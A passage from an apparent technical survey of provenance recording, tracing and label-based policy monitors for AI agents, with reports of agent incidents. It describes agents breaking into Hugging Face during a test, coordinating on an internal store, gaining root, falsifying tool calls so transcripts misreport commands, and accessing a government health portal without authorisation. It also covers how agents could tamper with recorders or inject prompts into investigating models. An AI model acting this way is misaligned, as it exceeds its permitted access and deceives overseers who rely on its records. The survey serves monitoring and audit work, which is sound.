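| Recording begins | The agent starts with 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| The agent starts the script | Process to child | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| The script writes the file | Process to file | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The script starts `mv` | Process to child | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| `mv` renames the file | None | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| The monitoring script starts `cat` | Process to child, but the parent has 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
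| `cat` reads the file | File to reader | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| `cat` exits | Exiting child to parent | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

When the script writes the file, for example, $C$ has its 1 in row 2 (the script) and column 3 (the file). The script's label is 1, so the product is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and ORing it with the existing labels sets the file's label to 1. When the monitoring script starts `cat`, the 1 is in row 6 and column 5. The monitoring script's label is still 0, so the product is all zeros.

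The exit rule changes a label only in the last row. Every process that descends from the agent already inherits the label, so with a one-bit label the exit rule can matter only outside the agent's process tree. There it can cause unrelated files to be labelled. From the last row onwards, every file that the monitoring script writes gets the label, even if the file has nothing to do with the agent.

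The problem is worse when a process outlives its parent, because Linux then gives it a new one, which may be `systemd`, the program that starts most services. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule may then add an edge to `systemd` instead of the original parent. If `systemd` also got the label, every service it started would inherit it, and the label would soon be of little use. They leave this for future work.

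The test ran 30 times with each of Agent-Warden's two ways of storing labels on both an x86-64 and an ARM64 machine, for a total of 120 runs. Manual inspection of the graph after each run found the expected edges and the complete chain every time. In the plotted run, a separate polling process tried to read the file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still connected the two.

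These results show that the implementation reliably follows its rules on a chain that Cui and colleagues chose in advance. The researchers don't report how many false edges Agent-Warden adds in ordinary use, or how many real chains it misses. Agent-Warden also doesn't block anything, so `cat` has already read the file by the time the `cat` process gets the label.

The rules track only what the agent influences. If the agent reads an unlabelled `.env`, no label changes, because the file has none to pass on. An operator could give `.env` a label of 1 at the start, but one bit cannot distinguish the contents of `.env` from anything else the agent has touched. A rule such as "data from `.env` must not reach the network" needs a separate label for each source. CamFlow allows this, since an object can hold any number of labels, each a 64-bit number.

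### What counts as the same object

The renamed file kept its label because the label belonged to the inode. A recorder that identified files by name would have lost the chain at `target_cpuinfo`. It could also mistake a new file for an old one, because a name can stay the same while the file behind it changes. In one of Hi-Fi's tests, simulated malware added a scheduled job by writing a file called `root.new` and then linking it under the existing name `root`. Hi-Fi recorded each step.

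Inode numbers are unique only within one file system, so Hi-Fi combines the number with the file system's identifier. It can then recognise a file on a portable drive even after the drive moves to another computer.

Processes are harder to identify because Linux reuses process numbers. One of Agent-Warden's storage methods, Warden-Hash, keeps labels in a table indexed by process number. It has to delete a process's entry when the process ends, or an unrelated process that later gets the same number could start with the old label. The other method, Warden-Local, attaches the label to the kernel's record of the process, so the label disappears when the kernel deletes that record. It likewise attaches file labels to inodes, the kernel's records of files. Warden-Hash should work on older kernels that can't attach labels this way, though Cui and colleagues tested both methods only on Linux 6.8.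 Both methods slowed the test workload by less than 4% on average.

These methods protect labels while the computer is running, but an investigator may read the record weeks later. Hi-Fi identifies many objects by a small number that it can reuse after the object is gone, so the investigator needs the creation and deletion records to tell which object a number refers to. CamFlow identifies each node by machine, boot (the period from one start of the machine to the next), object and version, so each end of a stored edge refers to exactly one state of one object, even after a restart.

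### How long a label lasts

Agent-Warden attaches file labels to the in-memory inode, a temporary copy of the inode on disk. The kernel can discard this copy when memory runs short, and a reboot always does, so a file can lose its label while remaining on disk. If an agent wrote a script on Monday and the machine restarted overnight, a scheduled job that ran the script on Tuesday would appear to have no connection with the agent.

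Cui and colleagues suggest storing the labels in the file system's extended attributes (small named values stored with each file) or in a separate database, though either would reduce speed. PASS already kept its records on disk beside the files, and its file system kept the history of old versions after their contents were gone. CamFlow can also preserve its state across reboots, but its documentation lists this as off by default.

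### Attempts and completed operations

LPM records an operation once the kernel has authorised it, but an authorised operation can still fail, for example because the disk is full. Agent-Warden waits for the result and counts a read or write only if at least one byte moved. This avoids false edges, which matters when later decisions depend on the edges.

A graph that records only completed operations cannot show that an agent tried to open `.env` five times and failed. Bates and colleagues consider refused attempts a different kind of information, because no data moved, so they leave them to the log of the security module that blocked them. But an agent can learn something from a refusal, so Chinaei's monitor adds denied calls to its graph. Anyone auditing an agent will probably need the security module's log as well as the provenance graph.

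### What happens inside a process

All of these recorders treat a process as a black box. PASS assumes that everything a process has read may have affected everything it writes afterwards. As a result, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues found `/bin/mount`, a program that attaches disks, in the history of files they had made with simple commands such as `sort a > b`. Linux's standard C library often reads a list of attached disks, and `mount` updates that list. The history was accurate, but it would not help anyone trace where the sorted data came from.

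Programs that handle many files in one run are harder to track accurately. When `mogrify`, a batch image converter, converts `a.png` and `b.png`, the kernel's record makes each new image appear to depend on both originals. Bates and colleagues modified `mogrify` to report which original each image came from. LPM accepts the report only if the program file matches a known good copy. For programs that already write logs, CamFlow can more simply attach each log entry to the version of the process that wrote it.

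Another approach is to divide a long run into smaller units of work, so that an output depends only on earlier inputs in the same unit (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016, *ProTracer*). *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) finds the units by analysing the program's code before it runs.

Agents make this problem worse, because the harness is a single process that may run for hours. With process-level tracking, once the harness has read one untrusted web page, every file it writes and every command it starts for the rest of the session appears to depend on that page. Tracking individual bytes wouldn't solve this, because the text goes through a language model, often on another computer, and the model can act on an instruction without copying any of its text. Dividing the process's activity into one unit per tool call would be more precise, but the model usually still has the web page in its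 context when it makes the next call, so the page may well have influenced that call too.

### Activity that leaves no edge

After a process maps a file into its memory, it can read and change the contents without another system call. Hi-Fi records the mapping and assumes that data flows whenever the mapping permits it. Similarly, when several processes share memory, CamFlow treats data that enters one of them as having entered the shared memory too. These assumptions add false edges to the graph in order to avoid missing real ones.

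Agent-Warden records neither kind of flow. Besides pipes, it also omits network connections and the local sockets that programs on the same machine use to exchange messages. For agents, the lack of network connections is probably the most serious gap. If `cat` in the example had sent the file to an outside server, the graph would have ended at `cat`. Agent-Warden also cannot detect information that one process conveys to another through the timing of its actions.

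Broader coverage takes years of work. Irshad and colleagues increased the number of system calls TRACE covers from 47 to 66 over four years. Even a recorder that covers everything on one machine doesn't capture what happens on other machines. Hi-Fi and CamFlow can match packets between two machines if both are recording, but when an agent downloads a page from an ordinary web server, the page's recorded history begins at the server's address.

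## Tracing an outcome back to the agent and its instructions

An audit usually starts with something that has already happened, such as a change to a configuration file or a connection to an unfamiliar server. The auditor wants to know which agent did it, at which step of its session, and what the agent had read that might have prompted the action. A provenance graph can usually identify the agent. Finding the step also requires the harness's records, and the auditor may end up with only a list of inputs that could have prompted the action.

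### Searching backwards and forwards

Suppose that `deploy.yml`, the file that controls how a project releases its software, has changed and nobody on the team remembers changing it. The recorder has stored ten edges, numbered in time order:

| Time | Edge | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `notes.md` → harness | The harness reads a file |
| 2 | web page → harness | The harness downloads a page |
| 3 | harness → shell | The harness starts a shell |
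| 4 | shell → `fix.py` | The shell writes a script |
| 5 | harness → Python | The harness starts Python |
| 6 | `fix.py` → Python | Python reads the script |
| 7 | Python → `deploy.yml` | Python changes the file |
| 8 | `changelog.md` → harness | The harness reads another file |
| 9 | `deploy.yml` → release job | A scheduled job reads the file |
| 10 | release job → outside server | The job sends data |

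*Backward tracing* follows the edges in reverse and ignores anything that happened too late to matter. Each node $v$ has a cutoff time $c(v)$. The search accepts an edge from $u$ to $v$ at time $t$ only if $t < c(v)$, and then sets $c(u)$ to the larger of its old value and $t$. Here it starts at Python with a cutoff of 7:

1. Two earlier edges lead into Python, from `fix.py` at time 6 and from the harness at time 5.
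2. The shell wrote `fix.py` at time 4, and the harness started the shell at time 3.
3. The search has now reached the harness twice, at times 5 and 3, so its cutoff is 5. The harness read `notes.md` and the web page before then. It read `changelog.md` at time 8, so the search leaves that file out.

*Forward tracing* works the other way. It records the earliest time influence could have reached each node and follows only later edges. From the change at time 7, it reaches the release job and the outside server, so the auditor knows the effects may have left the machine. From the web page, it reaches everything in the table except `notes.md` and `changelog.md`.

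The backward search shows that the agent wrote and ran a script that changed the file, but not where the idea came from. It might have come from `notes.md`, the web page, or the user's request, which isn't in this graph.

### Why the candidates multiply

An auditor can check two inputs by hand, but a harness that has been running all day may have read 500 files, all of them possible causes of its next action. If each file came from a different process that had read 40 other files, going back one more step adds as many as 20,000 more candidates. Security researchers call this growth *dependency explosion*.

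*MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ordinary intrusion investigations, a single computer can produce terabytes of logs a day, and attack-related events make up less than 0.001% of them. The hardest nodes to trace through are programs such as `bash`, which may interact with thousands of files and processes.

Investigators therefore have to prune the search. Discarding events that happened too late to have affected the outcome is safe as long as the timestamps are right. Other methods involve some guesswork. NoDoze, an earlier tracing system, scores events by how often they have occurred before and favours rare ones. DepImpact scores events by their features and passes the scores back from the alert to find the most important paths.

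Rarity is a useful clue when an intruder brings in a strange program, but much less useful when the intruder uses tools already on the machine. Agents nearly always use existing tools, so an agent that damages a project will probably do it with the same shell, Python and `git` commands it uses for legitimate work.

### Matching system events to the session

To find which of the agent's steps led to an outcome, the auditor has to match the processes in the provenance graph with the model's prompts, responses and tool calls. AgentSight does this without modifying the agent. It captures the traffic between agent and model inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable, and monitors the kernel to record program starts, file opens and network connections.

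Zheng and colleagues then match the two records in three ways. Process ancestry links each action to the agent that started the process. Timing links the action to a model response that arrived shortly before it, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. AgentSight also searches the arguments of later system calls for file names, addresses and commands from the response.

In the example, the model's response contains `python fix.py`, and the harness starts Python with that argument a fraction of a second later, which makes the match convincing. The change to `deploy.yml` is harder to match to the response, because it may come a minute later and the file's name may appear only inside the script. Ancestry has to connect the change to the Python process, which the earlier match connects to the response.

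Zheng and colleagues claim that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships" between intentions and system operations. That seems too strong, because they describe case studies but don't report how often AgentSight matches an event to the wrong response, which could happen when several similar commands run at once. AgentSight also discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent. This removes a lot of noise, but in the example it would lose the release job and therefore the connection to the outside server.

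After merging the records, AgentSight gives them to a second language model instructed to act as a security analyst. In the staged README attack, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded with high confidence that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. The 37 events are evidence that an auditor can check against the original records, while the model's conclusion, though correct in this case, is an opinion about them.

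An application can also record the links itself. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's provenance vocabulary with prompts, responses, model calls and tool executions. Developers mark each tool function in their code and wrap the interface to the model. When a marked tool runs, the system stores its inputs and outputs and links it to any model call that informed it. The wrapped code makes the model call and records it, so the system doesn't have to infer this link from timing.

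Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT for agent workflows in general, and their test case is a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice feeds into the next, so one error can affect the rest of the print. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a backward query retrieves the prompt, the response and the sensor data behind it. A forward query finds the later choices that depended on it. So far they have demonstrated these queries on a mock version of the planned workflow, and they call the evaluation preliminary.

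PROV-AGENT's records, like others made inside the application, would probably miss the change that `fix.py` made to `deploy.yml`. Combining them with kernel records would help, since the application can identify the model call precisely and the kernel can supply the file changes.

### Recorded influence and the agent's reasons

Even with complete records, the same action can have an innocent or a harmful explanation. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. A system log contains the same deletion whether the user asked for it or the agent followed instructions in a poisoned document.

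The Agent-BOM graph therefore has nodes for the agent's goals, context, reasoning and decisions as well as its models, tools and long-term memory. Each audit rule specifies where to start, what to trace backwards and forwards, and which conditions make the result a violation, such as a missing confirmation from the user. Including memory matters because an agent may save a malicious instruction in one session and act on it in another. A search limited to the second session would show the agent acting on its own notes but miss where the instruction came from.

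Li and colleagues implemented Agent-BOM for OpenClaw, a system for running agents, and reconstructed the attack chain in four composite scenarios. The scenarios cover the ten types of risk for which the researchers had written rules, so the reconstructions test whether the graph can represent known attacks and are much weaker evidence that an auditor would recognise a new one.

The reasoning nodes also need careful interpretation. If the model wrote "the page recommends changing `deploy.yml`" just before it wrote the script, that is better evidence than timing alone that the page led to the change. But the model might have made the change anyway, and its written reasoning may omit something that influenced it. An auditor could test the page's influence more directly by rerunning the session several times with and without the page and comparing how often the model makes the change. This requires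 access to the same model and a complete copy of the session.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, makes more limited claims for the evidence. Agent libOS is a layer of software between the agent and the resources it uses. Before sending a request to an outside service, it stores a record of what it is about to do, and later links this record to the tool call, the permission, any human approval and the result. These links show which records belong to the same operation, but not why the model requested it.

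Agent libOS also shows where evidence is missing. If it asks a service to delete a file and crashes before the reply arrives, it marks the outcome as unknown, so an auditor knows to check with the service. After restarting, it doesn't assume that the deletion failed or blindly resend the request. Zhang states that even a complete set of records doesn't prove that the service behaved honestly, and that an administrator with database access could alter the records.

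### Using language models to do the tracing

Wang and colleagues' Minos gives the backward search itself to language models. They describe tracing as a repeated choice. At round $t$, the investigator selects a set of candidate events $\mathcal{E}_t$ and adds the relevant ones to the attack graph $G^*$:

$$G^*_t = G^*_{t-1} \cup \{e \in \mathcal{E}_t : f(e, \mathcal{I}_t) = 1\}$$

Here $f$ judges whether event $e$ belongs to the attack, given the available information $\mathcal{I}_t$. Older systems choose the candidates and judge them with fixed rules or statistics. Minos uses language models for both:

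1. A planner guesses what the attacker probably did earlier and describes the events that would confirm it.
2. A second model turns the description into a database query. It counts the results before fetching any, and if there are more than 50, the planner has to narrow the search.
3. One model argues that an event is malicious, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides.
4. A memory component updates a summary of the attack and a list of its stages. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

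The search stops when the planner decides it has reached the attacker's point of entry, after 20 rounds without a new event, or after 75 rounds in total.

Wang and colleagues tested Minos on 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets. In the table, recall is the share of the true attack edges that a method found, and precision is the share of its returned edges that belonged to the attack. The true attack graphs averaged 24 edges.

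| Method | Recall | Precision | Average edges returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 0.72 | 0.14 | 129 |
| DepImpact | 0.66 | 0.24 | 68 |
| A single GPT-5.2 agent | 0.40 | 0.15 | 120 |
| Minos | 0.92 | 0.64 | 35 |

Minos is a large improvement. On average, it missed about two edges and added about 13 wrong ones, few enough for a person to check. It took about 21 minutes per attack, while NoDoze and DepImpact took seconds, but a manual investigation can take days.

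The results still depend heavily on the models' judgement. In one scenario, a single technique matched several stages in the MITRE catalogue, and Minos stopped too early and found only six of the eight edges. This is a serious error in an audit because the missed events are likely to be those nearest the original cause. Precision also fell from 0.64 to 0.33 when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-122B in every role except writing queries.

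The test was also easier than a real investigation in some ways. Each search began with an event that Wang and colleagues already knew to be malicious, whereas a real alert may be false. The datasets are public, so the models' training data may include accounts of the attacks.

It is also unclear whether the method would transfer to misbehaving agents. Minos uses a list of the usual stages of an attack to decide where to look, and without that list its precision fell to 0.28. An agent that breaks something by mistake, or while trying to finish its task, may not follow those stages. Prompt injection is also a risk, because an agent can choose file names and command lines that the investigating models then read.

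### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies started with separate records. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, which had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

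The connection emerged the next day, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. This is backward tracing across two organisations, whose records were each insufficient alone but had several objects in common.

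OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board, and on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Responders had traced each alert to a local cause, but nobody followed the messages forward to find out what else the agents were doing.

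METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied instead on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research for six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

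They could also trace instructions from one agent to another. One agent coordinated much of the work on the board. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to that agent. For those nine, an audit of only the original test instructions would miss an important influence.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. METR regarded the cases it found as small tests, but could not rule out others. There was so much material that METR used language models to search it, and the models missed some falsified calls that the investigators already knew about. Some activity was also missing from the data.

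A kernel record of program starts could have exposed the mismatch, but only if the agents couldn't alter it. OpenAI reports that agents obtained root access to the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, so they might have been able to tamper with a recorder inside that machine.

OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about the falsified calls. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered output in the transcripts it received. Both could be true if the logs and the transcripts were different records. However, METR thought that a model checking the agents' work would probably have read transcripts like the ones METR received.

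Accounts of the agents' motive also differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report likewise describes an attempt to find solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the agents' behaviour better. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed, incorrectly, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and finding more answers would not have helped with that.

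Even so, METR's conclusion is an inference from messages and written reasoning. METR had no access to the model mainly responsible, so it couldn't run new experiments on it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

### The Medicare portal

Investigators had less to compare after the access to an Australian government website in June 2026. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medical care when it gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. The government's own systems did not detect the access.

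OpenAI later found the incident by searching its records of old agent runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to June 18, which was early on June 19 in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. OpenAI told the government on September 10, 83 days after June 19.

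OpenAI could tell from its records that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. That finding is less reassuring if the records are incomplete. An independent check would need logs from the portal itself. The Australian government set out to investigate why its systems had missed the access.

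Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email. By then OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. Investigators in the Hugging Face case could work backwards from an alert, but there was no alert for the Medicare portal, so OpenAI had to search the runs themselves.

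## Writing rules that depend on where data has been

A monitor that has to stop a leak must decide before the data leaves the machine, while an investigation can take hours. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) reports that recorders such as Hi-Fi and LPM generally refused an operation only when they could not record it, for example because the kernel had run out of memory. CamQuery, which Pasquier and colleagues built on the CamFlow recorder, lets small programs in the kernel refuse an operation based on the history of the process or file involved.

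### Checking a label instead of searching the graph

Bates and colleagues had come close to this with LPM. Their application searched the provenance graph each time a program sent data over the network, and blocked the transmission if the data could have come from a confidential file. A search took about 21 milliseconds on a graph of 6.5 million nodes. Search time grew in proportion to the size of the graph, so the checks would keep getting slower on a busy machine, where the graph grows all day.

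CamQuery avoids the search by using labels. Whoever writes a rule supplies three short C functions. The first creates a label such as "confidential", the second copies the label from a node to the edges that leave it, and the third copies it from an edge to the node at the other end. In Pasquier and colleagues' example, the third function also raises a warning if the label reaches a network socket.

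CamQuery runs these functions at the LSM hooks, before the kernel acts, so a rule can also refuse the operation. It handles every edge into a node before any edge out of it, so a process that has just read a confidential file already has the label when it tries to connect. The same rule can run as an ordinary program outside the kernel, but there it can only report a violation, because the kernel doesn't wait for it.

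The person writing a rule chooses which kinds of edge carry the label and can set conditions on whole paths. For example, a rule could keep anything that arrives from the network off the disk until it has gone through a virus scanner.

Rules that depend on where data has been can fail if the record of that history is lost. Pasquier and colleagues give the example of a user who may read the recipe for Coca-Cola or for Pepsi, but not both. If somebody restores the machine to a snapshot from before the user read the first recipe, the label recording that read disappears and the user can read the second. CamQuery therefore assumes that nobody restores snapshots. That assumption may be hard to maintain with agents, because an operator might restore a project's files after a mistake while the agent's session continues and retains everything it has read.

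### How labels combine

In CamQuery's example, an object is either confidential or not, but most organisations have several degrees of secrecy, so a monitor needs a way to compare and combine them. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) arranges security classes in a *lattice*, a set with an order $\sqsubseteq$ in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If $a \sqsubseteq b$, then $b$ is at least as restrictive as $a$, and data labelled $a$ may move to a place labelled $b$.

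The *join* of two labels $a$ and $b$, written $a \sqcup b$, is their least upper bound. It is at least as restrictive as both ($a \sqsubseteq a \sqcup b$ and $b \sqsubseteq a \sqcup b$), and any other label that is at least as restrictive as both is also at least as restrictive as the join. An object that combines data from two sources gets the join of their labels.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use four degrees of confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret) and two of integrity (Trusted and Untrusted). Untrusted is the higher of the two because it brings more restrictions. Each full label is a pair, and the join works on each part separately:

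$$(\text{Sensitive}, \text{Trusted}) \sqcup (\text{Public}, \text{Untrusted}) = (\text{Sensitive}, \text{Untrusted})$$

A report that combines a company's inventory with text from a web page is therefore both confidential and suspect. Neither the inventory's label nor the web text's label ranks above the other, so a single scale could not represent them.

Agent-Warden's one-bit label is the smallest useful lattice, with 0 below 1 and OR as the join. ActPlane gives each source its own bit in a 64-bit number, so an object's label represents a set of sources, and the join is still OR.

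Joins never lower a label, so someone eventually needs *declassification*, the authorised removal of a label. For example, a company might trust a program to strip the names out of customer records and then release the result. Zheng and colleagues report that Flume and HiStar, two information-flow systems from the 2000s, made labels permanent by default, and ActPlane does the same. Whoever writes an ActPlane rule may clear that rule's labels, but an agent cannot clear labels it inherited from a higher authority. Tether has no declassification because its test policy didn't need any, though Sistla and colleagues say it would be easy to add.

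### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google, explain Tether with an agent that has access to `data/servers.csv`, a company's inventory. The user doesn't want the inventory to reach `api.github.com`, but the agent may upload ordinary status reports there. Tether keeps three pieces of state:

- the context label $\mathcal{T}$, which covers everything the agent has read into its session
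- the agent's privilege $\mathcal{P}$, either ordinary user or administrator
- the label map $\sigma$, which gives a label to each file and network address

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, traces its system calls and translates them into a short list of actions. Each action updates the state in a fixed way:

| Action | Effect on the state |
|---|---|
| Read file $r$ into the session | $\mathcal{T} \leftarrow \mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r)$ |
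| Write from the session to file $r$ | $\sigma(r) \leftarrow \sigma(r) \sqcup \mathcal{T}$ |
| Copy file $s$ to file $d$ | $\sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(s) \sqcup \text{loc}(d)$ |
| Upload file $s$ | None |

Here $\text{loc}(d)$ is the label of the folder that contains $d$. An upload changes nothing on the machine, so Tether only has to check it against the rules. The privilege changes when a command gains administrator rights. Tether's test policy forbids this once the agent has read anything Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted.

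At the start, the inventory is Sensitive and everything else is Public. A simple rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent then runs three commands:

| Command | Context label | Label of `scratch/report.txt` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Public | Allow |
| Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Public, then Sensitive | Allow |
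| Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Sensitive | Refuse |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checks only the command would have to treat them alike. The copy changed the file's label, so the same rule now produces a different result. Copying the inventory through several temporary files first would not change that result, because each copy passes the label on.

The context label stays Public throughout because `cp` copies data between files without showing it to the agent. This partly solves the problem of the long-running harness, since the session's label rises only when a command's output could carry the data into the session.

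Tether infers a copy when a process has read one file before it writes another. If the process has read several files, the destination gets the join of all their labels. A copy replaces the destination's old label. If the agent copied a public template over the report, the report would become Public again, whereas Agent-Warden's formula would leave the label in place.

The simple rule has a gap, because an agent that has printed the inventory could put its contents straight into the next command. Sistla and colleagues therefore give a fuller rule, which allows an upload only if

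$$\mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(s) \sqsubseteq \text{Public}$$

or the destination is on an approved list. (Only the confidentiality part of the labels matters here.) The fuller rule closes the gap at some cost. Suppose a script checks the inventory for errors and prints only "no errors found". Tether counts this as reading the inventory into the session, so the context label becomes Sensitive. None of the update rules ever lowers it, and the agent can no longer upload even a public file to `api.github.com`.

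### What a list of past events would need

A monitor could instead keep a log of events and check rules against it. Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, works this way. A rule can block the upload of a file if the log shows that the inventory was copied to that file, but somebody has to write a second rule to catch the case where the inventory was copied to another file first and then to the uploaded one.

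Sistla and colleagues count how many patterns this takes. With $m$ kinds of copying action and chains of up to $k$ steps, the author needs

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. Three kinds of action and four steps already require 120, and a chain of five steps gets past all of them. A catch-all rule could refuse to upload any file written after the agent read the inventory. That would catch every chain, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template. Sistla and colleagues chose the example to favour their own system, but the count applies to any rule language that has no labels on files and cannot repeat a pattern indefinitely.

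### Tests before commit

Many rules for agents concern the order of events, and a confidentiality scale doesn't help with those. An ActPlane rule has up to five parts: a source, a target operation, an effect, an optional condition and a reason. For a Python project, "run the tests before committing" could become:

```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT
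  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Run pytest again, then commit."
```

The source line labels the agent's process, and the label spreads to everything the agent starts. The target is any attempt to run `git commit`. The effect is `kill`, which ends the process. `block` would refuse the operation, and `notify` would only send the agent a message. The condition begins with `unless`, and the last line gives the reason sent to the agent.

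The word `since` makes the tests count only if they ran after the latest edit:

| Time | Event | Latest edit | Latest passing test | May the agent commit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent edits `src/app.py` | 10:00 | None | No |
| 10:05 | `pytest` passes | 10:00 | 10:05 | Yes |
| 10:10 | The agent edits the file again | 10:10 | 10:05 | No |
| 10:12 | `pytest` fails | 10:10 | 10:05 | No |
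| 10:15 | `pytest` passes | 10:10 | 10:15 | Yes |

Without the `since` clause, the test at 10:05 would permit every later commit in the session, including commits of untested code. The failed run at 10:12 would satisfy the test requirement without `exits 0`.

The rule is still weaker than the original instruction. `pytest` also exits with 0 after running a single passing test file, so the agent could satisfy the rule without running the full suite. A stricter rule could require a script that always runs the full suite and that the agent cannot edit.

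Rules about data have the same form. If the source is the file `.env` and the target is a network connection, ActPlane labels each process that reads the file and blocks that process's connections from then on. The label also passes to the files the process writes and to any process that later reads them, so the rule covers process B in the earlier example, which read only the report.

### A contract with three choices

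*ContractWarden* (2026), by several of Agent-Warden's designers, offers far fewer options. A person keeps a list $\mathcal{R}$ of files and folders worth protecting, and each task $\tau$ gets a contract that assigns one of three actions to every item:

$$\Gamma_\tau : \mathcal{R} \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}, \text{no egress}\}$$

"Allow" adds no restriction, and "deny" blocks all access to the file. "No egress" lets the task use the file locally but prevents any process that may have received the file's contents from sending data over the network. This option suits a file such as `.env`, which a program may need for its tests.

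Each process or object $x$ has a state $S(x) = \langle L(x), E(x) \rangle$. $L$ is a set of up to 64 bits that records which tasks may have influenced $x$, and $E$ is 1 if $x$ is under the network restriction. The join applies OR to both parts. For processes $P$ and $Q$ and an object $O$, such as a file or a pipe, the updates are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(Q) &\leftarrow S(Q) \sqcup S(P) && \text{when } P \text{ starts } Q \\
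S(O) &\leftarrow S(O) \sqcup S(P) && \text{when } P \text{ gets write access to } O \\
S(P) &\leftarrow S(P) \sqcup S(O) && \text{when } P \text{ gets read access to } O
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the contract marks `.env` as "no egress". When process A opens `.env`, ContractWarden allows it but sets $E(A)$ to 1. A then opens `report.txt` for writing, so the report's $E$ becomes 1, and process B gets the same value when it opens the report. If either process tries to send data to another machine, the kernel returns an error.

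$L$ spreads in the same way. The formula also gives B the bit of A's task, so ContractWarden would apply that task's "deny" list to B, even if B belongs to a different task. This prevents an agent from using another program to open a forbidden file, but it could surprise whoever is running that program.

A contract cannot require tests before a commit, or approve one destination and refuse another. These limits keep the whole policy short enough for a person to read in a minute or two. Anderson wanted the monitor to be small enough to verify, and the size of a policy also matters to the people who have to approve it.

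### Who writes the rules

CamQuery requires an engineer to write rules in C. These rules can test almost any condition on the provenance graph, but few people who use agents could write or check one.

Tether's language is easier to read, but the policy for its tests still had 24 rules with long lists of paths and exceptions. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy with help from a language model. The model proposed a version, and the researchers tried it on recorded agent sessions and checked that it still met their safety requirements. They repeated this until the policy stopped blocking too much harmless work. They compare this with SELinux, a system of detailed access rules for Linux, for which practical policies took about five years to develop. All the test tasks used the same 24 rules, and only the starting labels and the lists of approved paths and hosts changed. An engineer could therefore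 write the rules once for a whole organisation, and each project would set only its own labels and lists.

ActPlane has agents write the rules, because an agent working in a repository can find out which command runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the 607 policies they considered enforceable at system hooks. A Codex agent with GPT-5.5 received each policy, the repository's context and a guide to the rule language. All 607 translations compiled, though two needed a second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost 2.8 cents per policy, or about $17 in total. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a software engineer would cost roughly $11 per policy.

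| Feature of the translated rules | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Clauses that only notify the agent | 66% |
| Clauses that block an operation | 29% |
| Clauses that kill a process | 5% |
| Policies with a condition on the order of events | 28% |
| Policies that label files as sources | 95 of 607 |

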